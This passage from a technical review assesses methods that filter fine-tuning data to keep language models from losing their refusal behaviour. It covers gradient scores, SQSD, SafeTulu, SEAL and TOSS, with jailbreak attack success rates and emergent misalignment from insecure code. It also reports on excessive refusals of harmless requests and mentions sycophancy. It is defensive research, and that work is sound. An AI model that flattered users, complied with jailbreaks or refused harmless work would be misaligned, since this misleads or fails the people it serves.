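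Such a run would be useful because computing the gradients adds a lot of time. An epoch on Dolly took 21.6 minutes instead of 14.4, which the paper reports as a 51 percent overhead. The selector computes exact gradients with separate backward passes, and the ghost inner product could probably avoid much of the extra time.

Bach and colleagues put Dolly first in the sequence partly to reduce excessive refusals, but they do not report how often the models refused innocent requests. Some of the selector's advantage on AdvBench could therefore come from preserving excessive refusals along with the useful ones. If a developer added examples of refusals the model had already learned well, the loss filter and the preference for median gradients would tend to exclude them, so the method doesn't solve the problem of discarded refusals.

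### Whether the gradient itself is to blame

Gradient clipping, which scales down any batch gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, reduced the attack success rate on Qwen-2.5 much less than moderate-gradient selection did. Lowering the limit from the baseline's 1.0 to 0.5 cut the rate from 36.7 to 31.2 percent, and a limit of 0.1 gave 32.4 percent. Moderate-gradient selection gave 10.2 percent. This suggests that moving the parameters too far explains only part of the damage from large gradients.

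Bach and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from which samples the model trains on, since clipping keeps the high-gradient samples in the batch. This is plausible, but clipping is a weak test of it because the runs used AdamW. If a stricter limit shrinks every gradient by about the same factor, AdamW's scaling largely cancels the change. Clipping each sample's gradient before averaging, or lowering the learning rate, would test the effect of gradient length more directly. AdamW's scaling also supports their view, because the high-gradient runs on Dolly would not have taken proportionally longer steps than the others.

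The proposed mechanism is elastic reversion. On this theory, a safety-trained model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining because the pretraining data vastly outnumber the safety data, and high-gradient samples trigger the return. After training on these samples, the models' predictions were closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the safety-trained one. On LLaMA, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51 after high-gradient training and 0.68 after moderate-gradient training. These results fit the theory, but any change that made the model write less like a chat assistant could also produce them, even if it didn't affect refusal.

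Evidence from the gradients' direction is weaker. Bach and colleagues subtracted the safety-trained parameters from the pretrained ones to get a reversion direction, then compared it with the gradients of 500 Dolly samples. Cosine similarity over all parameters was only about 0.006, so they restricted the comparison to the 1,000 parameters in each part of the model that safety training had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the cosine was 0.119 for high-gradient samples and 0.104 for moderate ones. In the part of LLaMA's last layer that they highlight, the values were 0.104 and 0.102. The middle layers showed no effect. The paper's main table lists the Qwen model as 7B, but its appendix describes the 1.5B version.

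The sign of the cosine is also a problem. Training moves against the gradient, so under the definitions in the appendix, a positive cosine means that a training step moves the model away from its pretrained parameters. Unless the code uses the opposite sign, the result contradicts the theory it is meant to support. Bach and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary and say their selector does not depend on it.

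A simpler explanation is that high-gradient samples have short answers. In the audit, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the high-gradient group, 54.6 in the moderate group and 201.7 in the low group. Classification tasks made up 28.6 percent of the high-gradient group, about twice their share of Dolly, and questions about a given passage made up another 15.2 percent. Bach and colleagues call these samples format mismatches because the model's predictions favor a long reply, while the training answer is a word or two.

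Answer length could account for much of the difference in norms. Most training code averages the loss over an answer's tokens, and if the token gradients point in unrelated directions, averaging $T$ of them reduces the norm by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$. The low-gradient answers are 17.5 times as long as the high-gradient ones, which would make their gradient norms about 4.2 times smaller. Their loss per token is also 3.1 times lower. Multiplying the two factors gives 13, close to the measured ratio of average norms, which is 12.4 (16.77 to 1.35). This rough calculation suggests that ranking Dolly by gradient norm is similar to ranking it by short answer length and high loss per token.

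Terse answers could weaken refusal by teaching the model to go straight to the content. Reddy and colleagues examined the samples their own filter removed and also identified direct responses, along with failed attempts to use a tool, as possible reasons why benign-looking samples cause damage. Refusal seems to depend heavily on how a reply begins. When Guo and colleagues forced damaged models to start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the attack success rate fell from 85.7 to 34.9 percent for one model and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent for another, without further training. Bach and colleagues did not compare high-gradient and moderate-gradient samples of the same length, which would help separate the two explanations.

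Length does not seem to be the full explanation either. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that short answers get inflated scores when a method does not normalise the updates, although they do not always do more damage. They also tested Self-Inf-N, a 2025 score for finding benign samples with outlying gradients. For each of three models and two datasets, they took five groups of 1,000 samples, from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. If the score measured risk accurately, attack success rates would fall steadily from the top group to the bottom.

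| Model and dataset | Highest-ranked group | 2 | 3 | 4 | Lowest-ranked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 48.4 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 36.4 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 2.9 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 22.9 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 77.3 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

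The rates did not fall steadily in any of the six settings. The highest-ranked group did the most damage in two of them, and the lowest-ranked group did by far the most for Qwen3-8B on Alpaca. Self-Inf-N is not the plain gradient norm, so these results do not overturn the one on Dolly, but they are a reason to doubt that gradient size predicts safety damage on other data.

Avoiding the samples ranked most dangerous may also do little to preserve safety when training is aggressive. Guo and colleagues applied the selection procedure from the Self-Inf-N paper to Alpaca and fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 samples it ranked least dangerous. The attack success rate was 66.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for 100 random samples. For a version of the model with more safety training, the samples ranked least dangerous led to a higher rate than random ones, 70.6 percent against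 63.4 percent. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA had a much larger effect. The original model's rate was then only 2.4 percent after training on 100 Alpaca samples, although it reached 44.8 percent with 5,000.

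## Gradient scores aimed at safe and unsafe responses

GREATS takes its target from the task, so its scores do not distinguish useful samples that weaken refusal from useful samples that do not. The obvious fix is to keep the inner product but use safety examples as the target, such as harmful requests paired with refusals or with harmful answers. A developer can then remove the samples whose gradients have the largest inner products with those of the harmful answers.

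### Comparing a sample with harmful and safe answers

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used two small reference sets, which they call anchors. One pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. The other pairs the same requests with refusals or with reasons for not answering. They averaged the gradients within each set and scored a training sample by

$$s(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

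The score multiplied by the learning rate predicts how far a small step on $z$ shifts the model from safe answers towards harmful ones. Equivalently, it predicts the rise in the contrastive loss that Wu and colleagues used to measure the overlap between useful and harmful directions.

The second term is there because harmful answers and refusals have a lot in common. Both are fluent English, follow the chat format and discuss the same request. Suppose that the first of two parameters controls these shared features and the second controls whether the model complies. Let $g_{\text{harm}} = (3, 1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (3, -1)$, and take two samples with gradients of equal length:

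| Sample | Gradient | Product with harmful anchor | Product with safe anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | (4, −1) | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| K | (1, 4) | 7 | −1 | 8 |

A filter that used only the harmful anchor would remove J before K, even though a step on J slightly favours the safe answers and a step on K strongly favours the harmful ones. Subtracting the safe anchor cancels the contribution of the shared first parameter, so the filter would remove K first.

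He and colleagues also scaled the gradients to equal length, because raw gradients favoured short responses. They computed each gradient from only the first ten tokens of the response, since the opening usually shows whether a model is refusing or answering. A refusal may begin "I'm sorry, but", while a compliant answer may begin with the first item of a list. Including the many later tokens would dilute this difference.

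To test the ranking, they used keywords to filter malicious prompts and explicit harmful content out of Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on groups of 100 samples from one dataset or the other. A GPT-3.5 judge graded the responses to 520 harmful requests on a five-grade scale. The attack success rate is the percentage of responses that received the worst grade, and it was 0 percent before fine-tuning. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

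| Training samples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Highest scores, both anchors | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Lowest scores, both anchors | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Highest scores, harmful anchor only | 46.6 | 4.9 |
| Lowest scores, harmful anchor only | 53.1 | 47.9 |

Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring Alpaca samples reduced safety about as much as fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful ones, which gave a rate of 65.8 percent. The paper's main result of more than 70 percent comes from a different method, which compares hidden states instead of gradients.

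A filter keeps the lowest-scoring samples, so the low end of the ranking matters too. With only the harmful anchor, these samples were more damaging than the highest-scoring ones on both datasets. Adding the safe anchor corrected this on Alpaca. On Dolly, the lowest-scoring samples were still more damaging on average than random ones, although the runs varied a lot. The results therefore support using high scores to flag potentially harmful samples more than they support assuming that low-scoring samples are safe.

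Many of the damaging samples asked for lists or involved arithmetic. Randomly chosen list and arithmetic questions from Alpaca were also more harmful than random samples. To check whether the format itself was responsible, He and colleagues rewrote the responses of 100 random samples as lists, and the attack success rate rose from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. The rewriting mainly changed the layout of the responses, so content alone cannot explain the damage. A developer could filter out lists and arithmetic without computing gradients, but would lose a lot of ordinary data.

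Removing samples can also reduce task performance. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring samples led to an attack success rate of 19.4 percent, compared with 41.0 percent for random samples. Accuracy rose from 18.4 percent before training to 19.2 percent with the low-scoring samples and 21.0 percent with the random ones. He and colleagues describe these accuracies as similar, but the gain, small in both cases, was less than a third as large with the low-scoring samples.

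The ranking partly carried over to other models. Samples that scored high with Llama-2-7B-Chat also did more damage than random ones to Llama-3-8B (43.3 versus 25.9 percent) and Gemma-7B (48.8 versus 34.2 percent). But random samples did far more damage to these models than to Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the high-scoring samples accounted for less of the risk. Guo and colleagues later found that ordinary samples can cause similar damage under aggressive training, which also suggests that the risk is not limited to high-scoring samples.

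### Finding openly unsafe samples

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced DABUF, a method for removing a few openly unsafe samples from a large dataset. It ranks training samples by the cosine between their gradients and the gradient of an unsafe target set, then removes the highest-ranked ones. As in LESS, the method compresses the gradients by random projection, here to 8,192 numbers, and adjusts the training gradients for the optimiser.

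The natural target for gradient scores is a set of harmful outputs that the developer has observed. Pan and colleagues found that this works for short outputs but poorly for long ones. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. A long answer to one consists mostly of ordinary words, and their combined gradient can outweigh the gradient from the few unsafe passages.

For long outputs, DABUF takes its target from the training data. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, screens the whole dataset. People then check the candidates, fewer than 200 in each experiment, and the confirmed unsafe samples become the target. DABUF then uses attribution to find samples with similar gradients that the classifier may have missed.

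Pan and colleagues tested this on 41,573 benign conversations from UltraChat. They added 97 unsafe samples from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, in one experiment and 65 from XSTest-Response in another. In both experiments, they also added more than 120 harmful requests with safe responses. These make the test more realistic, because a filter should keep refusals even when their prompts resemble those of the unsafe samples.

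The unsafe samples made up about 0.23 percent of the data in the first experiment and 0.16 percent in the second. The paper gives the share as below 0.025 percent, which does not match its counts. Even at these higher shares, detection was difficult because a random selection of 100 samples would usually contain no unsafe ones.

The main measure was AUPRC, which summarises across all cut-offs what share of the removed samples are unsafe and what share of the unsafe samples the filter removes. DABUF improved on the best existing detectors by up to 7.5 percent for jailbreak data and 44.1 percent for gender bias.

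Pan and colleagues also retrained models on the filtered data and report that the retrained models were safer. The safety tests were small, with 30 held-out prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest, so one changed response moved the attack success rate by 3.3 or 5 percentage points.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, provides some further support. In a setting the paper calls "Homogenous", removing the 30 samples that LESS ranked as most unsafe improved the retrained model more than removing the 30 chosen by WildGuard, a safety classifier. The scores are averages over five rounds of generating responses, so they do not show how much results would vary between training runs.

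Both studies looked for samples that a person could recognise as unsafe. Their results show that gradients can supplement a content classifier, but do not show that gradients can find damaging samples among those that look innocuous.

### Directions taken from trained models

The gradient of a target set describes the model's first step towards that target. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues use the change over a whole training run instead. They train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Subtracting the original model's parameters from the first copy's gives a danger direction, and subtracting them from the second copy's gives a safety direction.

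Their score, SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), compares a sample's update with both directions. Let $\Delta W_m(z)$ be the change that one gradient step on $z$ would make to the model's $m$th weight matrix, and let $\hat V$ denote a direction scaled to length 1. Then

$$\mathrm{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert} \cdot \left( \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right)$$

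A high score means that the sample moves the model more towards the harm-trained copy than towards the safety-trained one. Without the scaling, each projection also has an interpretation in terms of loss. Write $\theta_d$ for the parameters of the harm-trained copy. To first order,

$$\big(-\eta \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_0; z)\big) \cdot (\theta_d - \theta_0) \approx \eta \big[ \ell(\theta_0; z) - \ell(\theta_d; z) \big]$$

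A sample's update therefore points towards the harm-trained copy if that copy finds the response easier to predict than the original model does.

The motivation comes from how models change during ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained three models on Dolly and Alpaca and measured how far the parameters moved in each direction. Movement along the danger direction grew steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or became slightly negative.

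Safety and the parameters changed at different rates. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on Dolly, the projection onto the danger direction first grew from 0 to 6, while a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The same update can therefore do much more harm at some points in training than at others.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues compute the gradients at starting points where safety changes quickly, including a checkpoint from a trial fine-tuning run, rather than at the original parameters. A developer needs this trial run and the two reference models before scoring samples with SQSD.

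Wang and colleagues tested SQSD in the same way as Self-Inf-N, by fine-tuning a separate model on each of five ranked groups. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for SQSD with a danger direction from the BeaverTails dataset and for their version of the two-anchor score.

| Model and dataset | Score | Highest-ranked group | 2 | 3 | 4 | Lowest-ranked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
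| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | Two anchors | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| | SQSD | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | Two anchors | 2.4 | 4.6 | 26.4 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| | SQSD | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | Two anchors | 56.6 | 50.4 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 16.9 |
| | SQSD | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Two anchors | 33.1 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 26.7 |
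| | SQSD | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |

Across three models, two datasets and two danger directions, the rates for SQSD fell steadily from the highest-ranked group to the lowest in 10 of 12 settings. The rates for the two-anchor score did so in only 1 of 6, and on Qwen3-8B its highest-ranked group was the least harmful. The version of the two-anchor score tested here differs slightly from the original method because it subtracts two safe anchors instead of one. The comparison also tests the ranking of a whole dataset, whereas He and colleagues concentrated on the two ends of the ranking.

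The figure of 10 out of 12 is probably too favourable. Wang and colleagues explain in an appendix that they sometimes chose another starting point when scores from the most sensitive one did not predict the outcomes. They list three settings where they did this, all counted as successes. The rates fell steadily in seven of the other nine. A developer could not make this choice without running the fine-tuning experiments that the score is supposed to replace.

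The transfer tests are more encouraging. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B also ordered the five groups correctly for Qwen3-14B, where the rate fell from 55.1 to 7.1 percent, and for Qwen3-32B, where it fell from 28.9 to 2.0 percent. The order was also correct when scores from the Llama models were used for the Qwen models and vice versa, and when scores from LoRA gradients were used for full fine-tuning.

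On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the full score gave a difference of 68.7 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. Removing the safety direction and using the danger direction alone reduced the difference to 64.5 points, and the order of the groups was no longer steady. Removing the scaling reduced the difference to 12.5 points, and the third group did the most damage.

The scaling mainly corrects for response length. The first and last tokens of a short answer are often hard to predict, and such an answer has few other tokens to bring down its average loss. But when Wang and colleagues sorted Dolly by length alone, fine-tuning on the group with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, led to an attack success rate of only 1.8 percent.

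### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF's compressed gradients to filter the Tulu 3 fine-tuning dataset. Their target was a set of 43,469 unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. They grouped these responses into clusters, because a single average might hide differences between kinds of harm, and compared each training sample with the nearest cluster. They then removed the 20 percent of samples with the highest similarity to create SafeTulu.

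The gradients all came from Qwen 3 0.6B, and the models trained on the resulting data were larger. The experiment had four arms: the full dataset, random removal of 20 percent, removal by an LLM judge that rated each sample's safety from 0 to 5, and removal by the two-anchor score. Each arm used three random seeds.

The first safety test was GCG, an automated attack that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and optimises the string against the model. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent.

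| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random removal | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| LLM judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Two-anchor score | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate on every model. The paper's claimed reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. On Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7 percent, a relative reduction of 22 percent. The relative reduction was 20 percent on the small Llama model and 14 percent on Olmo. It was 40 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, but the starting rate was low, and random removal alone accounted for 2.0 of the 4.7 points.

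The second test, ActorBreaker, spreads a harmful request over a conversation, starting with innocent questions about related people or objects and gradually moving towards the harmful goal. Compared with training on all the data, SafeTulu lowered the attack's success rate from 43.0 to 36.3 percent on Qwen, from 42.7 to 39.7 on the small Llama, from 47.0 to 43.3 on Olmo and from 41.7 to 37.7 on the larger Llama.

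These differences are smaller than most of the GCG ones and less certain. The standard error was 4.4 points for the Qwen baseline and 2.3 for the larger Llama trained on SafeTulu. The direction was the same on all four models, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. Reddy and colleagues note that their attack was probably weaker than the original because a smaller model planned the conversations.

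The experiment shows that SafeTulu is a safer training set than the alternatives. It doesn't show how much of any safety loss SafeTulu prevents, because the results table has no row for the models before fine-tuning.

Capability changed little. On Llama 3.1 8B, SafeTulu scored 31.6 percent on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 29.3 percent for the full dataset. The scores were 67.5 and 68.5 percent on GSM8K, and 55.2 and 55.3 percent on MBPP, respectively. On the small Qwen model, SafeTulu scored higher than the full dataset on all six capability tests, but the full-data runs varied widely, and removing data at random also improved all six scores.

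More frequent refusal does not explain the lower attack rates either. On OR-Bench, which measures refusals of harmless requests, SafeTulu models in three of the four cases refused slightly less often than models trained on all the data. In the fourth case, Olmo, the rate rose from 49.5 to 51.1 percent. Refusal rates were high for all the models, at about half to two thirds of the requests.

### How strong the comparison is

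The LLM judge is a weaker baseline than it seems. It removed between 15.4 and 15.7 percent of the samples from each of seven mathematics, coding, table and science subsets. Reddy and colleagues take the nearly equal rates on mathematics as a sign that the judge reacts only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that most of these samples received the same low score. The method breaks ties at random, so it would have chosen most of the samples to remove at random.

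If random removal took about 15.5 percent of the harmless samples, the judge had flagged only around 5 percent of the whole dataset before it reached samples with tied scores. This fits the results at other cut-offs on Llama 3.2 1B, where judge-based removal lowered the GCG rate from 38.0 to 35.0 percent when it removed 10 percent of the data, but raised it to 39.0 percent when it removed 20 percent. Even at its best setting, the judge did worse than the gradient filter, which reached 30.3 percent, but the gap was smaller than the main comparison suggests.

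SafeTulu compares samples only with unsafe responses, a design that He and colleagues found unreliable, yet it did better than the two-anchor score, which also uses safe responses. The clusters may have helped. For the two-anchor baseline, Reddy and colleagues averaged over many kinds of harmful responses, while He and colleagues used ten examples from a single category and suspected that mixing categories would add noise.

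SafeTulu may still suffer from the lack of a safe anchor. The filter removed 39.4 percent of WildJailbreak samples and 41.0 percent of WildGuardMix samples, about twice its overall rate, although both subsets are meant to teach safe behaviour. One removed sample was a short refusal of a request for illegal pornography. Like J in the worked example, it has a prompt close to those in the target set but a safe response.

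The effect of removing more data is consistent with this concern. On Llama 3.2 1B, the GCG rate fell from 38.0 percent with no filtering to 35.0, 33.7 and 30.3 percent when the filter removed 5, 10 and 20 percent of the data, but rose to 39.0 percent when it removed 40 percent. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the judge starts removing data that supports safety once it runs out of harmful samples, and the gradient filter could do the same after removing more data. They do not report a version that keeps all refusals, which would test this directly.

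### What the filter removed

The filter's removal rate varied across similar-looking mathematics datasets. It removed 7.9 percent of NuminaMath, 17.2 percent of a set of problems written for invented characters, and 19.4 percent of a set modelled on GSM8K. To look for patterns, Reddy and colleagues compared words in the removed and retained samples within each subset. They divided the removal rate for samples with a given feature by the rate for the whole subset.

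| Subset | Feature | Relative removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Python error message | 1.71 |
| PersonaHub | Request for a Python function | 1.74 |
| PersonaHub | Calculus or differential-equation modelling | 0.51 |
| CodeAlpaca | General discussion of software architecture | 1.75 |
| CodeAlpaca | Runnable code in the response | 0.89 |
| Persona mathematics | Algebraic manipulation | 0.70 |
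| WildChat | English | 1.46 |

A typical NuminaMath sample with an error message contains code that fails, followed by an acknowledgement of the failure and another attempt. The filter also tended to remove arithmetic told as a story and to keep solutions that set up and simplify equations. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance.

The coding data fit this account only partly. Requests for a simple function were more likely to be removed, but so were long architectural discussions, while responses with runnable code were slightly more likely to be kept. Length does not explain the pattern, since the removed samples were clearly shorter in only 6 of 11 major subsets. Reddy and colleagues call all these patterns suggestive rather than established. Retraining after removing only the samples with Python errors, for instance, would show whether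 those samples do harm.

### Tracing harmful behaviour to insecure code

Unsafe responses are a plausible target when the developer is worried about refusal. A harder case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could connect the code to these answers.

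They used two models that already showed the behaviour, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and one on Mistral-Small-24B. They asked each model open questions unrelated to code and kept the responses that another model, Claude 5 Opus, judged clearly misaligned. They then scored 6,000 insecure code samples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average gradient similarity to these target responses.

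The AUC, here the probability that a random insecure sample outscores a random secure one, was 0.865 for Mistral. For Qwen it was 0.604, not far above chance. With the original models, before training on insecure code, it was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen.

The method needed harmful outputs collected after training and the trained model to compute the gradients. It could help an investigator trace a problem to its source, but the results do not show that a developer could have used it to foresee the problem. Untrained Qwen coding models of five sizes gave AUCs between 0.507 and 0.590, with the smallest model closest to chance.

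Training itself may also explain some of the separation. The models had already learned from the insecure samples but not from their secure counterparts, so the two groups could produce different gradients for that reason alone. Reddy and colleagues report no test with harmless responses as the target. If the insecure samples also scored higher on that test, the separation would be weaker evidence about harmful behaviour.

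The scores transferred in only one direction. When the trained Mistral model computed gradients for the Qwen model's harmful responses, the AUC dropped slightly, from 0.865 to 0.832. When Qwen computed gradients for Mistral's responses, the AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247. Secure samples then usually scored higher than insecure ones, so a filter with that target would have removed mostly secure samples.

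Reddy and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and those of SafeTulu, where gradients from one small model helped several others. Insecure code is only indirectly connected to harmful advice, and they expect such a connection to depend more on the particular model than general safety degradation does.

### Dependence on the target set

The choice of target also changes the results in less extreme cases. In the study by He and colleagues, 45 of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca samples were requests for lists when the target was harmful examples about illegal activities, while 32 were mathematics or unit conversions when the target was examples of hate speech. For SQSD, the average difference in attack success rate between the highest and lowest groups was 55 percentage points with the danger direction from BeaverTails and 44 with one from Aegis, another unsafe dataset.

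The score also depends on which part of the response is used. The first ten tokens capture the decision to refuse, but miss cases where the response begins with a warning and then complies. SimpleLoRIF uses the whole response, which may give more weight to topic and style. None of these studies compares the two choices with everything else held fixed, so it is unclear whether SafeTulu's better results come from the longer text, the clusters or the larger target set.

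Most of the tests, apart from DABUF's experiment on gender bias, also measure only whether a model complies with harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only general safety degradation and one target set, and did not examine specific behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their method could use sycophantic responses as a target. However, each new harm would need its own examples and retraining test, because a sample that does not weaken a model's refusals may still encourage flattery.

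## Loss-based safety scores and their hidden-state rivals

Comparing two models' losses on the same sample gives more information about safety than either loss alone. Suppose one copy of a model is trained on harmful answers, giving parameters $\theta_h$, and another is trained on ordinary task data, giving $\theta_u$. If both stay close to the original parameters, the difference $\ell(\theta_u; z) - \ell(\theta_h; z)$ indicates how far a gradient step on $z$ moves the model in the direction from the task-trained copy to the harm-trained one. SQSD measures a similar movement but needs a gradient for every sample, while this difference needs only two forward passes per sample. RHO-Loss already compares two models' losses in this way, but its reference model represents the task, whereas the safety methods compare a harm-trained model with a task-trained one.

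### SEAL and the two-level problem

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, give each fine-tuning sample a learned number $\omega_i$ and convert these numbers into weights $\sigma_i(\omega)$ with a softmax. They choose the numbers by placing one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains a model on the weighted fine-tuning data, reaching the parameters $\theta_\omega$ that minimise $\sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z_i)$. The outer problem looks for the $\omega$ that gives this model the lowest average loss on a separate safe dataset:

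$$\min_{\omega}\ \bar\ell_{\text{safe}}(\theta_\omega)$$

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change of weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model alongside the selector. One copy, $\theta$, trains on a mixture of the safe data and the weighted fine-tuning data. The other, $\hat\theta$, trains on the weighted fine-tuning data alone. After each step on a sample $z_j$, the selector changes by

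$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha \big[\ell(\theta; z_j) - \ell(\hat\theta; z_j)\big] \nabla \sigma_j(\omega)$$

Suppose a sample has a loss of 2.0 under the model copy that also sees safe data and 1.4 under the other copy. The gap is 0.6, so the sample moves down in the ranking. Fitting the safe data made the sample harder to predict, which suggests that the two conflict. A sample with losses of 0.8 and 1.3 has a gap of −0.5 and moves up. The gap is the RHO-Loss score with the safe data as the holdout set and the sign reversed, so a higher value means a lower rank.

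However, the experiments use a lighter version that drops $\hat\theta$. Shen and colleagues argue that a large enough model could bring the loss on every fine-tuning sample close to zero, so they replace the second loss with zero, leaving only $\ell(\theta; z_j)$. Because the softmax weights have a fixed sum, samples with above-average losses tend to fall in the ranking, while those with below-average losses tend to rise. The rule then resembles FLOW, except that the reference model has trained on safe data.

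The choice of safe data therefore matters a great deal. RedOrca, the fine-tuning set in the main tests, combined 90,000 samples from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. The safe dataset was another 112,000 samples from SlimOrca. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the weight on the fine-tuning data started at zero and rose by 0.03 per epoch for three epochs, so the copy trained mostly on SlimOrca. In effect, SEAL ranked samples by how well a SlimOrca-trained model could predict them. That should separate RedOrca's two sources, but partly by style rather than safety. The lowest-ranked samples include advice on training a dog to attack people, but also a harmless sentence saying that the European University Association is based in Brussels.

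### What SEAL achieved

Shen and colleagues kept 80 percent of RedOrca, close to the share that came from SlimOrca. They had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement over standard fine-tuning. They did not report ASR. HH contains dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, HEx-PHI contains harmful instructions, and SlimOrca measures task performance. DSIR selects samples whose word sequences resemble the safe data, while SafeInstr adds a few safety examples.

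| Method | Llama-3, HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca | Merlinite, HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.8 | 56.3 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 54.0 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 53.6 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 76.7 | 61.5 | 55.8 |
| SEAL and SafeInstr | 67.2 | 77.3 | 53.9 | 76.4 | 64.9 | 53.8 |

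SEAL beat random selection on both safety tests for both models. SafeInstr, which doesn't use a learned selector, did slightly better than SEAL on HEx-PHI for Merlinite-7B. Combining the two gave the highest HEx-PHI win rates, which suggests that filtering bad samples and adding good ones are partly complementary.

SEAL's advantage over random selection disappeared when Shen and colleagues kept only 20 percent of the data. On Merlinite, random selection improved the average safety win rate by 15.2 points over standard fine-tuning, and SEAL by 14.5 or 14.2 points, depending on the model that trained the selector. With 80 percent of the data kept, SEAL's gains were 15.7 and 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection. Training on much less data can therefore protect safety about as well as choosing the data carefully, although SEAL's task scores at 20 percent were slightly higher.

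SEAL also helped little when the data contained no openly harmful samples. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a benign subset of OpenOrca, using a cleaned version of Alpaca as the safe dataset. SEAL's win rates were 52.0 percent on HH and 52.6 percent on HEx-PHI, compared with 50.2 and 53.5 percent for random selection. Alpaca may have been a poor choice of safe dataset, since fine-tuning on it can weaken refusal.

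### TOSS and the score of a single token

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, apply the loss comparison to individual tokens. Their method, TOSS, trains one reference model on harmful requests with harmful answers and another on good examples of the task. The score of token $y_j$ is

$$S(y_j) = -\log p_{\theta_u}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) + \log p_{\theta_h}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

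A token scores high if its loss is high under the task-trained model and low under the harm-trained model. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and removes the top 10 percent from the training loss. The model still takes a removed token as input when it predicts the next one, but it is no longer trained to produce the removed token.

These invented losses for a harmless four-token answer show why scoring whole samples can waste data:

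| Token | Loss, task-trained model | Loss, harm-trained model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Lisbon | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| is | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| sunny | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

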